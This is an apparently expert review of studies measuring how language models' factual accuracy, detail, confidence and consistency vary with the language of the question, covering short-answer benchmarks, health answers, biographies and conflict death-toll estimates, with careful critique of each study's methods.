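MultiLoKo leaves out topics that are known worldwide. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared such topics with local ones in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*. Their test, KoLasSimpleQA, has 2,147 questions in nine languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Czech and Thai. The general questions come from Wikipedia articles that exist in the most languages, and the local questions come from articles that exist in only one. GPT-4o drafted the questions and native speakers checked them.

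GPT-4o scored 90.2 out of 100 on the general questions and 37.6 on the local ones. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. GPT-4o also graded the answers, but other models showed similar drops. Jiang and colleagues then translated the questions into English before asking them. This raised most models' scores on general facts in most languages, but the models usually did better on local facts in the original language.

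The difference between languages depends on the model as well as the fact. For *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025), native speakers from Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine wrote questions about things that are well known at home but not abroad, and translated them into English themselves. An LLM marked the answers. The table shows each model's average percentage of correct answers in the three local languages, and how many percentage points higher it scored in the local language than in English on questions about each country. A minus sign means that the model did better in English.

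| Model | Average in local languages | Lead, Czechia | Lead, Slovakia | Lead, Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.5% | 2.4 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4% | 2.2 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | −3.1 | −0.6 | −2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0% | −6.9 | −6.0 | −8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.6% | −7.5 | −7.9 | −3.2 |

GPT-5 and Gemini did better in the local language for all three countries, while the three open-weight models did better in English. A plausible reason is that a small model loses more by working in Czech than it gains from matching the language to the topic. Some gaps are too small to mean much. For example, GPT-5's one-point lead in Ukrainian comes from about four of the 370 Ukrainian questions.

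The judge also skewed the comparison toward English. On a separate set of questions about Czechia, human graders marked 58.7% of Llama 3.3's Czech answers and 52.5% of its English answers correct, while the judge marked 57.4% and 56.0% correct. Across the human-graded models, the judge accepted about eight wrong answers per hundred in English and two per hundred in Czech. This could explain Llama 3.3's three-point English lead in the table, but probably not the two smallest models' leads of seven or eight points on the same questions.

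Results from India also depend on the model. In *Better To Ask in English?*, Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues (2025) asked models 200 questions, mostly about India, in English and 19 Indian languages. An LLM judge rated factual accuracy from 1 to 5. Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, scored 3.69 in English, 3.45 in Hindi and 2.69 in Bengali. GPT-4o, which the team tested in only three languages, scored 4.24 in English, 4.32 in Hindi and 4.11 in Marathi. The paper nevertheless concludes that models do better in English than in any Indian language. The questions were originally in English, which may have favored English. The published scores for Odia and Urdu, two of the lowest, are identical for every model and measure, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

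Rohera and colleagues asked GPT-4o in English and Marathi who established the Bahmani Sultanate, a medieval state in southern India. The model named the same founder in both languages but dated the founding to 1347 in English and 1431 in Marathi.

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these tests, put 1,064 questions about local culture and history to 21 models, including some from 2026, five times each. The questions cover 11 languages, and the models answered each question in its own language. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the judge, came first with 68.7 on the same kind of score as in KoLasSimpleQA, and GPT-5.5 came second with 55.6. Gemini scored 79.7 in French and 52.8 in Japanese, but this difference does not measure an effect of language, because the Japanese set contained more of the difficult questions.

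Low scores can also come from caution. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French and 11.3 in Chinese. It gave no definite answer to 39% of all the questions, more than any other model, but when it answered, it was right 64.5% of the time, second only to Gemini. If it gave fewer definite answers in Chinese, its score there is a poor measure of how many Chinese facts it had learned.

Chen and colleagues also compared questions in the original language with English translations, and the English versions scored higher, 25.5 to 21.1. This is surprising, because the team found direct evidence for the answer in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. One possible reason is that a translator has to interpret obscure local terms, which may give the model a clue. The local language therefore tends to produce better results when people write about a fact mainly in that language and the model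 is competent in it, but there are exceptions even then.

Models' confidence is a poor guide to whether their answers about local facts are correct. Jiang and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. On average, their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 13 percentage points for general questions and 50 for local ones. In MSQA, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence.

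### Questions with several correct answers

Correctness scores can miss a difference between languages when a question has more than one correct answer. Manev repeatedly asked four models (Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick) about seven kinds of fact in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean. Manev measured the gap between languages as the Jensen-Shannon distance between the answers, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

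The average distance between answers ranged from 0.126 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.282 for Bulgarian and Korean. By topic, it was 0.405 for occupations, 0.397 for cities of origin, 0.363 for religions and 0.125 for capitals. Most countries have only one capital, but a person can have several occupations, such as actor, singer and producer. Some of the distance may reflect differences in precision rather than disagreement, since "Christianity" and "Catholicism" can count as different answers.

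The pattern was similar at both temperatures, which Manev takes as a sign that it wasn't random. But this similarity doesn't replace a same-language baseline. Small samples produce some distance even without a language effect, so a distance of 0.126 is weak evidence of one and 0.282 is better.

Manev then tried three ways to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions the way it answered them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The simplest was to instruct the model to take the perspective of a typical person born, raised and living in Germany, Spain or Bulgaria. The second was *steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations while it writes. The third was to train small add-on sets of weights on examples of the preferred answers.

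All of these methods brought the English answers closer to the target. In one version of the test, which used only questions whose answers had differed between languages, the instruction reduced the distance from 0.524 to 0.396 for German and from 0.583 to 0.490 for Bulgarian. For Spanish, the distance fell from 0.466 to 0.411, a change small enough to be due to chance. Steering had similar benefits but more side effects. In one Bulgarian run, it made the results worse for 182 ordinary facts and better for 36.

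The instruction did not contain the answers, so the model must already have been able to produce them in English. Manev concludes that the inconsistency is "at least partly a selection problem", meaning the model has several answers available and the language of the question affects which one it gives. This is convincing for cases like Boris Spassky's two citizenships. But most of the distance remained after the instruction, and the study tried these methods on only one model. The instruction also named a country, so its effect may come from the cultural setting rather than the language. The study's main measure does not show whether the new answers were more accurate, and the experiment did not test whether a model can recover a fact it gets wrong in a weaker language.

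### Rejecting false statements

People also use chatbots to check things they have heard. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reject false statements as reliably in one language as in another. It took 500 facts from Wikidata and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the true and false versions into sentences in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese. Five models then judged whether each sentence was true.

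Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88% of the true statements in Korean and 85% in German, so a test with only true statements would have shown no problem in Korean. But when the false statements had a plausible but wrong subject, the model rejected 56% of them in German and 29% in Korean. When they had a plausible but wrong object, the gap was 28 percentage points. Mistral Nemo had smaller drops of the same kind in Korean and Japanese.

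A tendency to answer "true" explains part of this. A model that called everything true would accept every true statement, but also every false one. Subtracting the share of false statements a model accepts from the share of true ones it accepts gives a fairer comparison. For Llama and the plausible subjects, the difference is 57 points in English, 41 in German and 18 in Korean, so the model was worse at telling true from false in Korean.

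Qwen3 14B had the opposite tendency. It rejected 75% of the same false statements in Korean but accepted only 22% of the true ones, so its high rejection rate doesn't show that it could recognize errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no comparable drop in Korean or Japanese, but it had written the sentences, which gave it an advantage. Llama 3.1 does not officially support Korean or Japanese. The large gaps were in two fairly small models, and larger ones may not have them.

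### Missing knowledge or failed recall

A model that gives a wrong answer in Bengali may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it, mostly from English text, and fail to recall it when asked in Bengali. More Bengali training text could help in both cases, but a user could get the right answer by switching to English only in the second.

The simplest way to tell these explanations apart is to ask each question in both languages. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) calls a question "knowledge-dark" if a group of 23 models does no better than chance on it both in English and in the original language. If the models succeed in only one language, the fact is not missing, although a bad translation could also cause the failure in the other. If they fail in both, the fact may still be there, since a different wording might bring it out.

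Hupkes and Bogoychev's results allow a rough estimate of how often each explanation applies. Of the local questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in the local language or in English, it answered only 46% correctly in both. Combined with its average scores, this means that out of 100 local questions it got about 20 right in both languages, 15 only in the local language, 8 only in English and 57 in neither. The 23 it got right in just one language look like failed recall in the other, though some may be due to wording, because the study did not test a second English phrasing. The model may not have known the answers to the other 57, although strict grading probably accounts for a few.

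Failed recall is clearest when a question is translated into a language that has little to do with its topic. Libovický and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate their Czech questions into Ukrainian. Llama 3.3 70B answered 57.5% of them correctly in Czech and 56.2% in English, but only 30.0% in Ukrainian. An annotator rated 90 of 100 sample translations as perfect, so translation errors are unlikely to explain most of the drop. The model had learned many of these facts but could not produce them in Ukrainian.

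*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with a purpose-built test. The researchers chose topics with a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, wrote questions in that language and translated them into the other 11. The eight models they tested struggled to answer the translated questions, even when they could answer the originals well.

Evidence also suggests that models lack some knowledge, especially of local facts. Jiang and colleagues examined the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote before answering. When the final answer to a general question was wrong, the correct one had often appeared somewhere in the reasoning. This was much less common for local questions, where the correct answer usually did not appear at all.

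A comparison of two small models also suggests that the training text matters. On the 84 French questions in MSQA, the French-oriented CroissantLLM got 11 right, while Qwen3 1.7B, a general multilingual model of the same size, got 3. The models differ in other ways, and Chen and colleagues describe the comparison as evidence of a trend rather than a controlled experiment.

Asking a question repeatedly can reveal facts that a model only sometimes recalls. Chen and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers per question and found that the best of them was correct much more often than a single answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a model is more likely to guess correctly at least once in 32 attempts, so one correct answer is weak evidence that it had learned the fact.

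Researchers can test the explanations more directly when they control the training text and know which facts appeared in which language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an English model further trained on Persian text. The researchers tried to prevent it from answering in Persian by other means, such as learning the facts from the Persian text or guessing from superficial clues. Facts carried over to Persian only if they were well represented in the English text, and even then not always. Missing knowledge and failed recall can therefore both occur in the same model.

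*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) offers an explanation for failed recall. In its controlled training experiments, models failed to transfer facts between languages when they formed a separate internal representation of a fact for each language instead of a shared one. The separation began very early in training. It is unclear how far this applies to the largest commercial models.

A third possibility is that the model recalls the fact but writes it in the wrong language. *PolyFact* (2026) found that a common failure in languages that use the Latin alphabet was to give the correct answer in English. If grading requires an answer in the language of the question, this counts as wrong, although a reader might still understand it.

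### What short answers leave out

Short factual tests show how accurate answers are, including some figures, but show almost nothing about omitted detail. Hupkes and Bogoychev told models to answer curtly, and Manev's instructions ruled out explanations. A reply of one name or number has no room for exceptions or warnings. If a test asked for the daily limit of the painkiller in the invented example, a model that answered 4,000 mg in both English and Turkish would get full marks in both languages, even if its usual Turkish answer left out the warning about liver disease.

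The tests don't measure citation reliability either. A closed-book test that asks only for the answer gives the model no reason to name a source. Libovický et al. and Chen et al. gave some models retrieved documents in additional experiments, but they graded only the answers, not whether the models cited the documents correctly.

Two correct answers can also come with different explanations. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* compared the reasoning of six models in seven languages, using only pairs of responses with correct final answers. Average similarity was between 0.77 and 0.86 on an automatic measure of whole responses, where 1 means identical, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on another measure based on matching individual steps. The two scales are not directly comparable, but in two language pairs, human judgments of whether the reasoning was equivalent agreed better with the step-by-step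 measure.

In *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025) tested slightly longer answers, which can show some omissions. They wrote 54 school questions that a student could answer in a sentence and listed the words that a good answer needs. For "What is photosynthesis?", the list included "sunlight", "carbon dioxide" and "glucose". Bilingual evaluators checked the answers for these words and rated each answer from 1 (no errors) to 3 (clearly incorrect).

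Llama 3.1 70B included 97% of the listed words in English, 87% in Farsi, 77% in Hindi and 69% in Hebrew. The share of listed words is only a rough measure of detail, since a good answer can phrase the same idea differently. The average error ratings were 1.09 in English, 1.06 in Farsi, 1.13 in Hindi and 1.44 in Hebrew. The Farsi, Hindi and Hebrew answers were all less complete than the English ones. The Hebrew answers were also less accurate, while the Farsi and Hindi answers were about as accurate as the English ones.

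## Tests with long written answers

Researchers can see what a model leaves out only if they let it write at length, as chatbots normally do. Long answers have no single correct version, so each study needs something to compare them with. Some studies compare every answer with the English one, some check claims against Wikipedia, and some supply a text and check whether it supports everything in the answer. Which language does best depends partly on the comparison used.

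### Health answers compared part by part

Schlicht and colleagues asked four models 426 health questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. One question was whether stopping denosumab, an osteoporosis drug, raises the risk of spinal fractures. Two of the models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the continually updated version of it that ran in ChatGPT. The other two were Llama 3 70B and Command R+, which anyone can download.

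GPT-4o then divided each answer into five parts: the core answer, health benefits and outcomes, guidelines and evidence, caveats for individuals, and advice on public health or seeing a professional. It compared each German, Turkish or Chinese part with the English one and labeled the pair consistent, partially consistent, contradictory or irrelevant. A missing part counted as irrelevant. GPT-4o and human annotators often chose different labels from among the last three, so the team merged those into "inconsistent". That label covers everything from a minor extra remark to a direct contradiction.

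The table shows the percentage of inconsistent pairs for one OpenAI model and one open model.

| Part of the answer | GPT-4o, German | GPT-4o, Chinese | GPT-4o, Turkish | Llama 3, German | Llama 3, Chinese | Llama 3, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core answer | 23 | 24 | 29 | 26 | 31 | 31 |
| Benefits and outcomes | 31 | 41 | 46 | 52 | 58 | 62 |
| Guidelines and evidence | 38 | 42 | 49 | 74 | 69 | 78 |
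| Caveats for individuals | 60 | 63 | 69 | 72 | 82 | 85 |
| Public health and professional advice | 47 | 43 | 48 | 66 | 71 | 82 |
| Average | 40 | 43 | 48 | 58 | 62 | 68 |

The other two models had similar results. Average inconsistency was 40% to 48% for the OpenAI models and 58% to 68% for the open ones, depending on the language. For the core answer alone it was much lower, at 15% to 29% and 26% to 38%. Someone who asks whether it is risky to stop taking denosumab will probably get the same basic answer in all four languages, but with different evidence and caveats. (The paper's text lists caveats and professional advice among the consistent parts, but its own figures show the opposite.)

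Missing guidelines or evidence explain only some of the inconsistency. Llama 3 included neither in 77 of its 426 Turkish answers and 23 of its 426 English ones. Even if these answers were all to different questions, they would account for only 100 inconsistent pairs, or 23% of all pairs, while 78% of pairs were inconsistent. In most of the inconsistent pairs, both answers included guidelines or evidence, but the content didn't fully match.

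All four models' answers were least consistent with their English answers in Turkish and most consistent in German. The Turkish result may partly come from the questions. The team machine-translated them and found problems in about one in six of those it checked, whereas the German questions came with the original collection. German led Chinese by only two to five percentage points, and GPT-4o, the judge, agreed less with human annotators in German (kappa 0.50) than in Turkish (0.66) or Chinese (0.71).

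A bigger problem is that the study has no same-language baseline. Schlicht and colleagues collected one answer per question in each language and did not test a second English wording. English answers to two wordings of the same question would probably also contain different caveats and mention different research, but they would be less likely to differ on the core answer, which is often a yes or no. Some of the pattern in the table might therefore appear within English too, and the study can't show how much.

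The study also doesn't show which answer was right when two differed, because verified answers were available only in English and German, and the team did not grade the models against them. In some cases, both may have been right. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of osteoporosis. American guidelines use bone density and a tool with about ten variables to estimate a patient's fracture risk, while those of German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 variables besides bone density, age and gender. An English answer based on the American guidelines and a German answer based on the German-speaking countries' guidelines would count as inconsistent.

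Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model's medical answers should be the same in every language or adapt to the culture. Anthropologists favored adaptation, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided.

### Named studies and different numbers

Schlicht and colleagues also read 50 sets of answers per language themselves. The English answers often included more detail, such as the names of research organizations, specific findings and precise examples. An English answer about whether curcumin helps memory described a 2018 study in the *American Journal of Geriatric Psychiatry* in which people took supplements for 18 months. The German answer mentioned only "some clinical studies".

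The team found such differences even in pairs that counted as consistent, so the percentages in the table don't reflect all the missing detail. In the denosumab example, both answers warn of fractures and recommend switching to another drug, such as a bisphosphonate. But only the English answer names two bisphosphonates and adds that fractures can occur within months of stopping denosumab.

The English answers named more studies, but their citations are not necessarily more reliable. Schlicht and colleagues did not report checking whether those studies existed or supported the claims.

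When answers contained numbers, such as quantities or the years of studies, the English values often differed from those in other languages, though the paper gives no count. In its example, "moderate" coffee drinking meant three to four cups a day in the English answer and one to two in the Chinese answer. Despite these conflicting definitions, the health claims were compatible. According to the English answer, three to four cups don't raise the risk of heart disease, and according to the Chinese one, one to two cups may be good for the heart. The difference was worse when the question was whether glacier milk powder relieves hangovers. The English answer was that there was no proof that it does, while the Turkish answer was that it can.

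An older study, *Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2023; not the similarly titled Indian study by Rohera and colleagues), found differences in the same direction. It used an automatic grader to compare GPT-3.5's health answers with reference answers in English. On one set of questions, answers more comprehensive than the reference were 39% less common in Hindi than in English, 12% less common in Chinese and 11% less common in Spanish. Three English answers contradicted the reference, compared with five in Spanish, 14 in Chinese and 47 in Hindi. GPT-3.5 is long outdated, so these results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

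### Agreement with English in 30 languages

*Found in Translation* applied the comparison with English to 30 languages and 12 models. Its 150 questions need a factual explanation and cover subjects from college chemistry to African history. The score is the F1 of precision and coverage against the same model's English answer, so 1 would be a perfect match. The table gives the averages for six of the models.

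| Model | All languages | Latin script | Indic scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

All 12 models' answers agreed less with their English answers in languages with Indic scripts, such as Hindi and Tamil, than in languages with the Latin alphabet. Training in a language makes a large difference for some models. Aya Expanse 8B's agreement with its English answers averaged 0.56 in the languages its developer had included in its training and 0.09 in the others. For Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the corresponding figures were 0.66 and 0.62.

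The differences can be large. When asked about Mendel's laws of inheritance, the small Llama model gave a 365-word answer in English that explained three laws. The Hindi answer was 85 words long when translated. It mentioned two laws, called them the second and the third, and described them incorrectly.

In the round-trip test, even the same English answer scored only 0.86 to 0.94 after translation, so a score of 0.68 does not mean that 32% of the content was wrong or missing. The researchers did not compare two separate English answers to the same question. These would probably score even lower than the translated answer, since the model could choose different examples each time. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.68 and 1 is due to language.

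Differences between groups of languages are better evidence. GPT-4o scored 0.11 lower in Indic scripts than in the Latin script. Translation and grading may account for some of that, since they produced differences of up to 0.08 between languages in the round-trip test. But they can't plausibly explain the drop of 0.26 for Llama 3.3 70B or 0.48 for Aya Expanse 8B.

### How often long answers are wrong

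Obaid ul Islam and colleagues estimated error rates in 30 languages without using English answers as the standard. They picked articles from each language's own Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write two questions about each article, 51,133 in total. Eleven open models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters answered the questions. The team used its trained detector to compare the answers with the articles and corrected the results for the detector's known errors.

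Averaged across languages, the models' error rates were between 7% and 12% of tokens. Sindhi had the lowest rate, at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%. Sindhi's low rate is surprising because the language has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles. Across the 30 languages, error rates did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia.

This doesn't mean that the models know as much in Sindhi as in English. The questions came from different articles in each language, so the Sindhi ones may have been easier. The team also used only fairly long articles with a history of collaborative editing, which may have excluded the most obscure subjects in small Wikipedias. For Sindhi and Hebrew, the correction relies on errors that GPT-4 inserted, not on human annotations. These problems make the ranking of individual languages uncertain and could hide a real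 correlation.

Differences between models were easier to interpret because all the models answered the same questions. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had lower error rates overall than those with 1.7 to 3 billion. Models that officially support more languages had higher error rates, but that correlation comes from a few model families that also differ in other ways.

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found a clear difference between languages in another kind of task. In their test, MultiWikiQHalluA, each question comes with a Wikipedia article that contains the correct answer word for word. Anything in the model's answer that the article does not support counts as an error, even if it is true. The table shows the percentage of answers in which an automatic classifier found at least one such error.

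| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7 | 17 | 52 | 60 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2 | 4 | 12 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Cogito Qwen 32B | 1 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Cogito Llama 70B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 19 |

Every model did best in English, followed by German, Danish and Icelandic. The share of unsupported tokens rose in the same order, from 2% in English to 15% in Icelandic for Cogito Llama 70B.

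Some of the gap may come from the classifier. Thoresen and Smart warn that it may mark too many correct passages as errors, particularly in lower-resource languages. Models also split Icelandic words into more tokens than English ones, which gives the classifier more chances to find an error. This matters most for the percentages in the table, which count an answer as containing an error if even one token is marked. The team trained the classifier on false answers written by GPT-5-mini, and these may differ from the tested models' mistakes.

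The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. A model that is given the article mainly has to read the language and write it correctly, which is harder in Icelandic if the model was trained on little Icelandic text. When a model answers from memory, its error rate also depends on how difficult the questions are and how many specific claims it makes. MultiWikiQHalluA covers only four languages and does not measure how complete long answers from memory are.

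### Biographies and the choice of Wikipedia

In the first multilingual tests of this kind, in 2024, models wrote biographies, and FActScore measured the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the results still show how much the scores depend on the reference text.

Shafayat and colleagues asked for biographies of people who led their countries in 2015 and checked them against English Wikipedia. GPT-4's average precision was 0.63 in Spanish and German, 0.62 in Swahili and English, 0.61 in French, 0.58 in Bengali, 0.52 in Arabic and 0.49 in Korean and Chinese. Precision in the low-resource languages had improved a great deal from the previous generation, GPT-3.5, which scored 0.12 in Bengali.

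The low Chinese score comes partly from the grading. When the team checked the system against human-graded texts, it scored Chinese versions 0.040 too low and English ones 0.014 too high. Adjusting for both errors reduces the gap between English and Chinese from 0.13 to about 0.07. Grading Chinese remains difficult. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports that a modified FActScore gave an average precision of 53.9% on translated Chinese data, 7.8% lower than human judgments.

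Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, had six open models write biographies of 485 well-known people in 19 languages. They checked the biographies first against English Wikipedia and then against Wikipedia in the language of each biography, to compare the two as references. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl.

| Languages | Score against English Wikipedia | Score against own-language Wikipedia | Claims per biography (English check) |
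|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 70.3% | 82 |
| High-resource, such as Spanish and Japanese | 69.3% | 58.5% | 73 |
| Medium-resource, such as Turkish and Hindi | 61.3% | 47.8% | 59 |
| Low-resource, such as Bengali and Swahili | 47.6% | 44.4% | 34 |

With English Wikipedia as the reference, medium-resource languages scored about 10 points below English. With their own Wikipedias, they scored more than 22 points below. The biographies were the same, so the extra gap came from the checking. (For English, both columns use English Wikipedia, so the difference of 1.5 points there gives some idea of the noise.)

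One cause is that non-English Wikipedias contain less. Shafayat and colleagues found that Korean articles about famous people averaged 1,521 words in English translation, compared with 5,144 for the English articles about the same people. A correct claim is more likely to be missing from the shorter article. When they scored the same English biographies against different Wikipedias, the errors were larger for editions with shorter articles. Combining several European editions nearly removed the error.

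The grader is another possible cause. Mistral 7B, a small model, had to work in every language to check claims against the local Wikipedia, and it often translated the claims into English without being instructed to.

Using English Wikipedia as the standard also biases the scores. Chataigner and colleagues translated article summaries from the other Wikipedias into English and scored them against the English edition as if a model had written them. These translations scored much lower than the English summaries did against themselves. A model that repeated the Japanese article about someone would therefore lose points for facts that the English article leaves out. The 485 people were also famous enough to have articles in all 19 languages, and many were American, so the study could not show how well models write about people known mainly in one country.

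The language of the prompt also affected the scores. Biographies in low-resource languages scored 47.6% against English Wikipedia when the researchers asked for them in the same language, and 56.9% when they asked in English. The models could evidently write more accurately in these languages than they did when prompted in them. But the researchers excluded answers in the wrong language, so the two scores come from different sets of answers.

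### Why error rates and fact counts disagree

Shafayat and colleagues found that GPT-4 had slightly higher precision in Spanish, German and Swahili than in English. Its English biographies contained the most correct facts because they were longer. The paper's summary says that English has an advantage on both measures, but the precision figures for GPT-4 don't support this.

The number of correct claims is the total number of claims multiplied by precision. Swahili's precision was 0.619 and English's was 0.615, a difference of less than 1%. An English biography therefore contains more correct facts than a Swahili one if it makes just 1% more claims. In the table of 19 languages, multiplying the averages gives about 59 supported claims per English biography and 16 per biography in a low-resource language. English leads by a factor of 1.5 in precision but 3.6 in supported claims. (These are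 rough figures, because the scores include a penalty for very short answers.)

Longer answers can also contain more errors without having a higher error rate. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, and that these contained more false tokens in total. But answer length and error rate had almost no correlation across languages (−0.05).

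Vague answers also have an advantage on error rates. The English sentence about curcumin gives a year, a journal, a duration and a result, any of which could be wrong. The German sentence about "some clinical studies" is almost impossible to get wrong, but it gives the reader nothing to look up. Shafayat and colleagues note that FActScore counts "attended MIT" and "attended a renowned university" as one fact each.

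Rates per token have a further problem when a model splits words into tokens differently in different languages. If a foreign surname takes one token in English and five in Hebrew, the same wrong name adds one false token to the English count and five to the Hebrew count. The Hebrew answer also has more tokens in total, but not necessarily five times as many, so the rates can differ even when the errors are the same. Counting false claims instead of false tokens avoids this problem.

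None of these figures measures how much of a complete answer the reader got. That requires a measure of coverage as well as precision, such as the one Jafari and colleagues use. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues left coverage out because many languages still lack the resources for measuring it. Their finding that error rates are unrelated to the amount of text in a language therefore doesn't rule out large differences in detail between languages.

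### Whether length measures detail

In *English-Czech Output Bias in LLMs*, Tichá, Přibyl and Krátká (2025) compared answers by length, which is much easier to measure than coverage. They used 48 questions about elementary geometry, such as what a square and a rectangle have in common. On one morning in June 2025, they put every question in Czech and English to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and two modes of Microsoft Copilot.

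The English answers were longer on average in all six. The difference ranged from 54 words for ChatGPT to 167 for Copilot's slower mode, and differences this large were very unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers asked each question only once per language, so they can't compare the gap with the ordinary variation between repeated answers to the same question. They also sent the English questions through a connection in Florida and the Czech ones from the Czech Republic, so the chatbots may have responded to the location as well as the language.

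Word counts exaggerate the gap because Czech has no articles and often uses one word where English needs two or three. The researchers therefore counted characters too, and the English answers were still longer, but by a smaller margin. Copilot's faster mode wrote 60 more words in English but only 174 more characters, about the length of 30 English words.

The team did this study because of a surprising result in their earlier one on school geometry, *AI in the Classroom* (2025), where most models had given more detailed answers in Czech. That study used different questions and looked at the geometric features in the answers, not their length. Both results can be right. For example, a Czech answer could list more properties of a rhombus in fewer words, while the English one is longer because it includes an introduction, an encouraging remark and a summary.

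Evidence from other studies is similarly mixed. The short Hindi answer about Mendel's laws left out most of the content, and GPT-4's short Bengali biographies contained fewer correct facts than its English ones. But Schlicht and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Llama 3 tended to write longer answers in English and German than in Turkish and Chinese, yet the German answers often had less specific detail than the English ones. A large difference in length is a reason to check for missing content, but it doesn't show what is missing. Tichá and colleagues plan to check their geometry answers for missing content by marking the definitions, properties, examples and reasoning steps in each one.

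## Experiments on figures, dates and units

Very little research isolates the effect of a question's language on the accuracy of figures in the answer. Short factual tests usually score dates and quantities together with names, and Schlicht and colleagues noted conflicting numbers in health answers but did not count them. Other experiments cover parts of the problem. One tests answers about death tolls, which are often disputed. Some change the unit or number format but mostly keep the language the same, and several supply the figure and test whether the model can translate it or calculate with it. No published experiment seems to have measured how far off current chatbots are when asked for the same settled figures in many languages.

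### Death tolls of airstrikes

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular Israeli and Turkish airstrikes. They asked in the language of the side that carried out the strike and in the language of the group it hit, using Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish ones. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

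The strikes came from a dataset of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which records the date, place and death toll of violent events, largely from international news reports. The researchers picked 50 strikes at random from each conflict. Each question named the attacker, the date and the place, such as the Nuseirat refugee camp on August 21, 2014. GPT-3.5 translated the questions from English, answered each one 50 times per language at a temperature of 0.6, and translated its answers back. The researchers took the figures from the resulting 10,000 answers by hand. Native speakers checked a sample. The researchers told the model in the prompt that it was an expert in quantitative military history, because more ordinary instructions had produced too many vague answers.

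The researchers used a simple average, not a regression. For each strike, they took the mean figure in each language and divided the difference by the average of the two means. They then averaged the results across strikes, leaving out those without usable figures. The estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, with a standard error of 11 percentage points, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with a standard error of 12. A rough 95% interval for Hebrew and Arabic runs from 12% to 56%, so the Hebrew estimates are fairly clearly lower, but by an uncertain amount.

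The "34% lower" figure is the difference between the two languages' figures divided by their average, so it is not an ordinary percentage. If the Arabic answers about a strike average 20 deaths, a 34% gap puts the Hebrew average at 14.2. That is 29% below the Arabic figure, and the Arabic figure is 41% above the Hebrew one. A University of Zurich press release, *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts*, describes the Arabic estimates as 34% higher, which is not an ordinary percentage either. The journal's figures replace those in the preprint by Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), which reported a gap of 27%, also with an uncertainty of 11 points.

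GPT-3.5 sometimes denied that a strike had happened or described a different event. It did this 50 times in Hebrew and seven times in Arabic, and 52 times in Turkish but never in Kurdish. Many Turkish answers mentioned 13 dead in a cave, apparently a reference to captives killed by the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, in 2021. The main results exclude all these answers. Counting them as zero deaths would widen the average gap to more than 50%, but it would also treat denying a strike as estimating that nobody died in it.

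The researchers also asked what had happened in each strike. The Arabic answers mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often as the Hebrew ones, children's deaths six times as often and female victims three times as often. The word "terrorist" was more than six times as common in the Hebrew answers. Kurdish answers mentioned civilian casualties about 50% more often than Turkish ones and children's deaths ten times as often.

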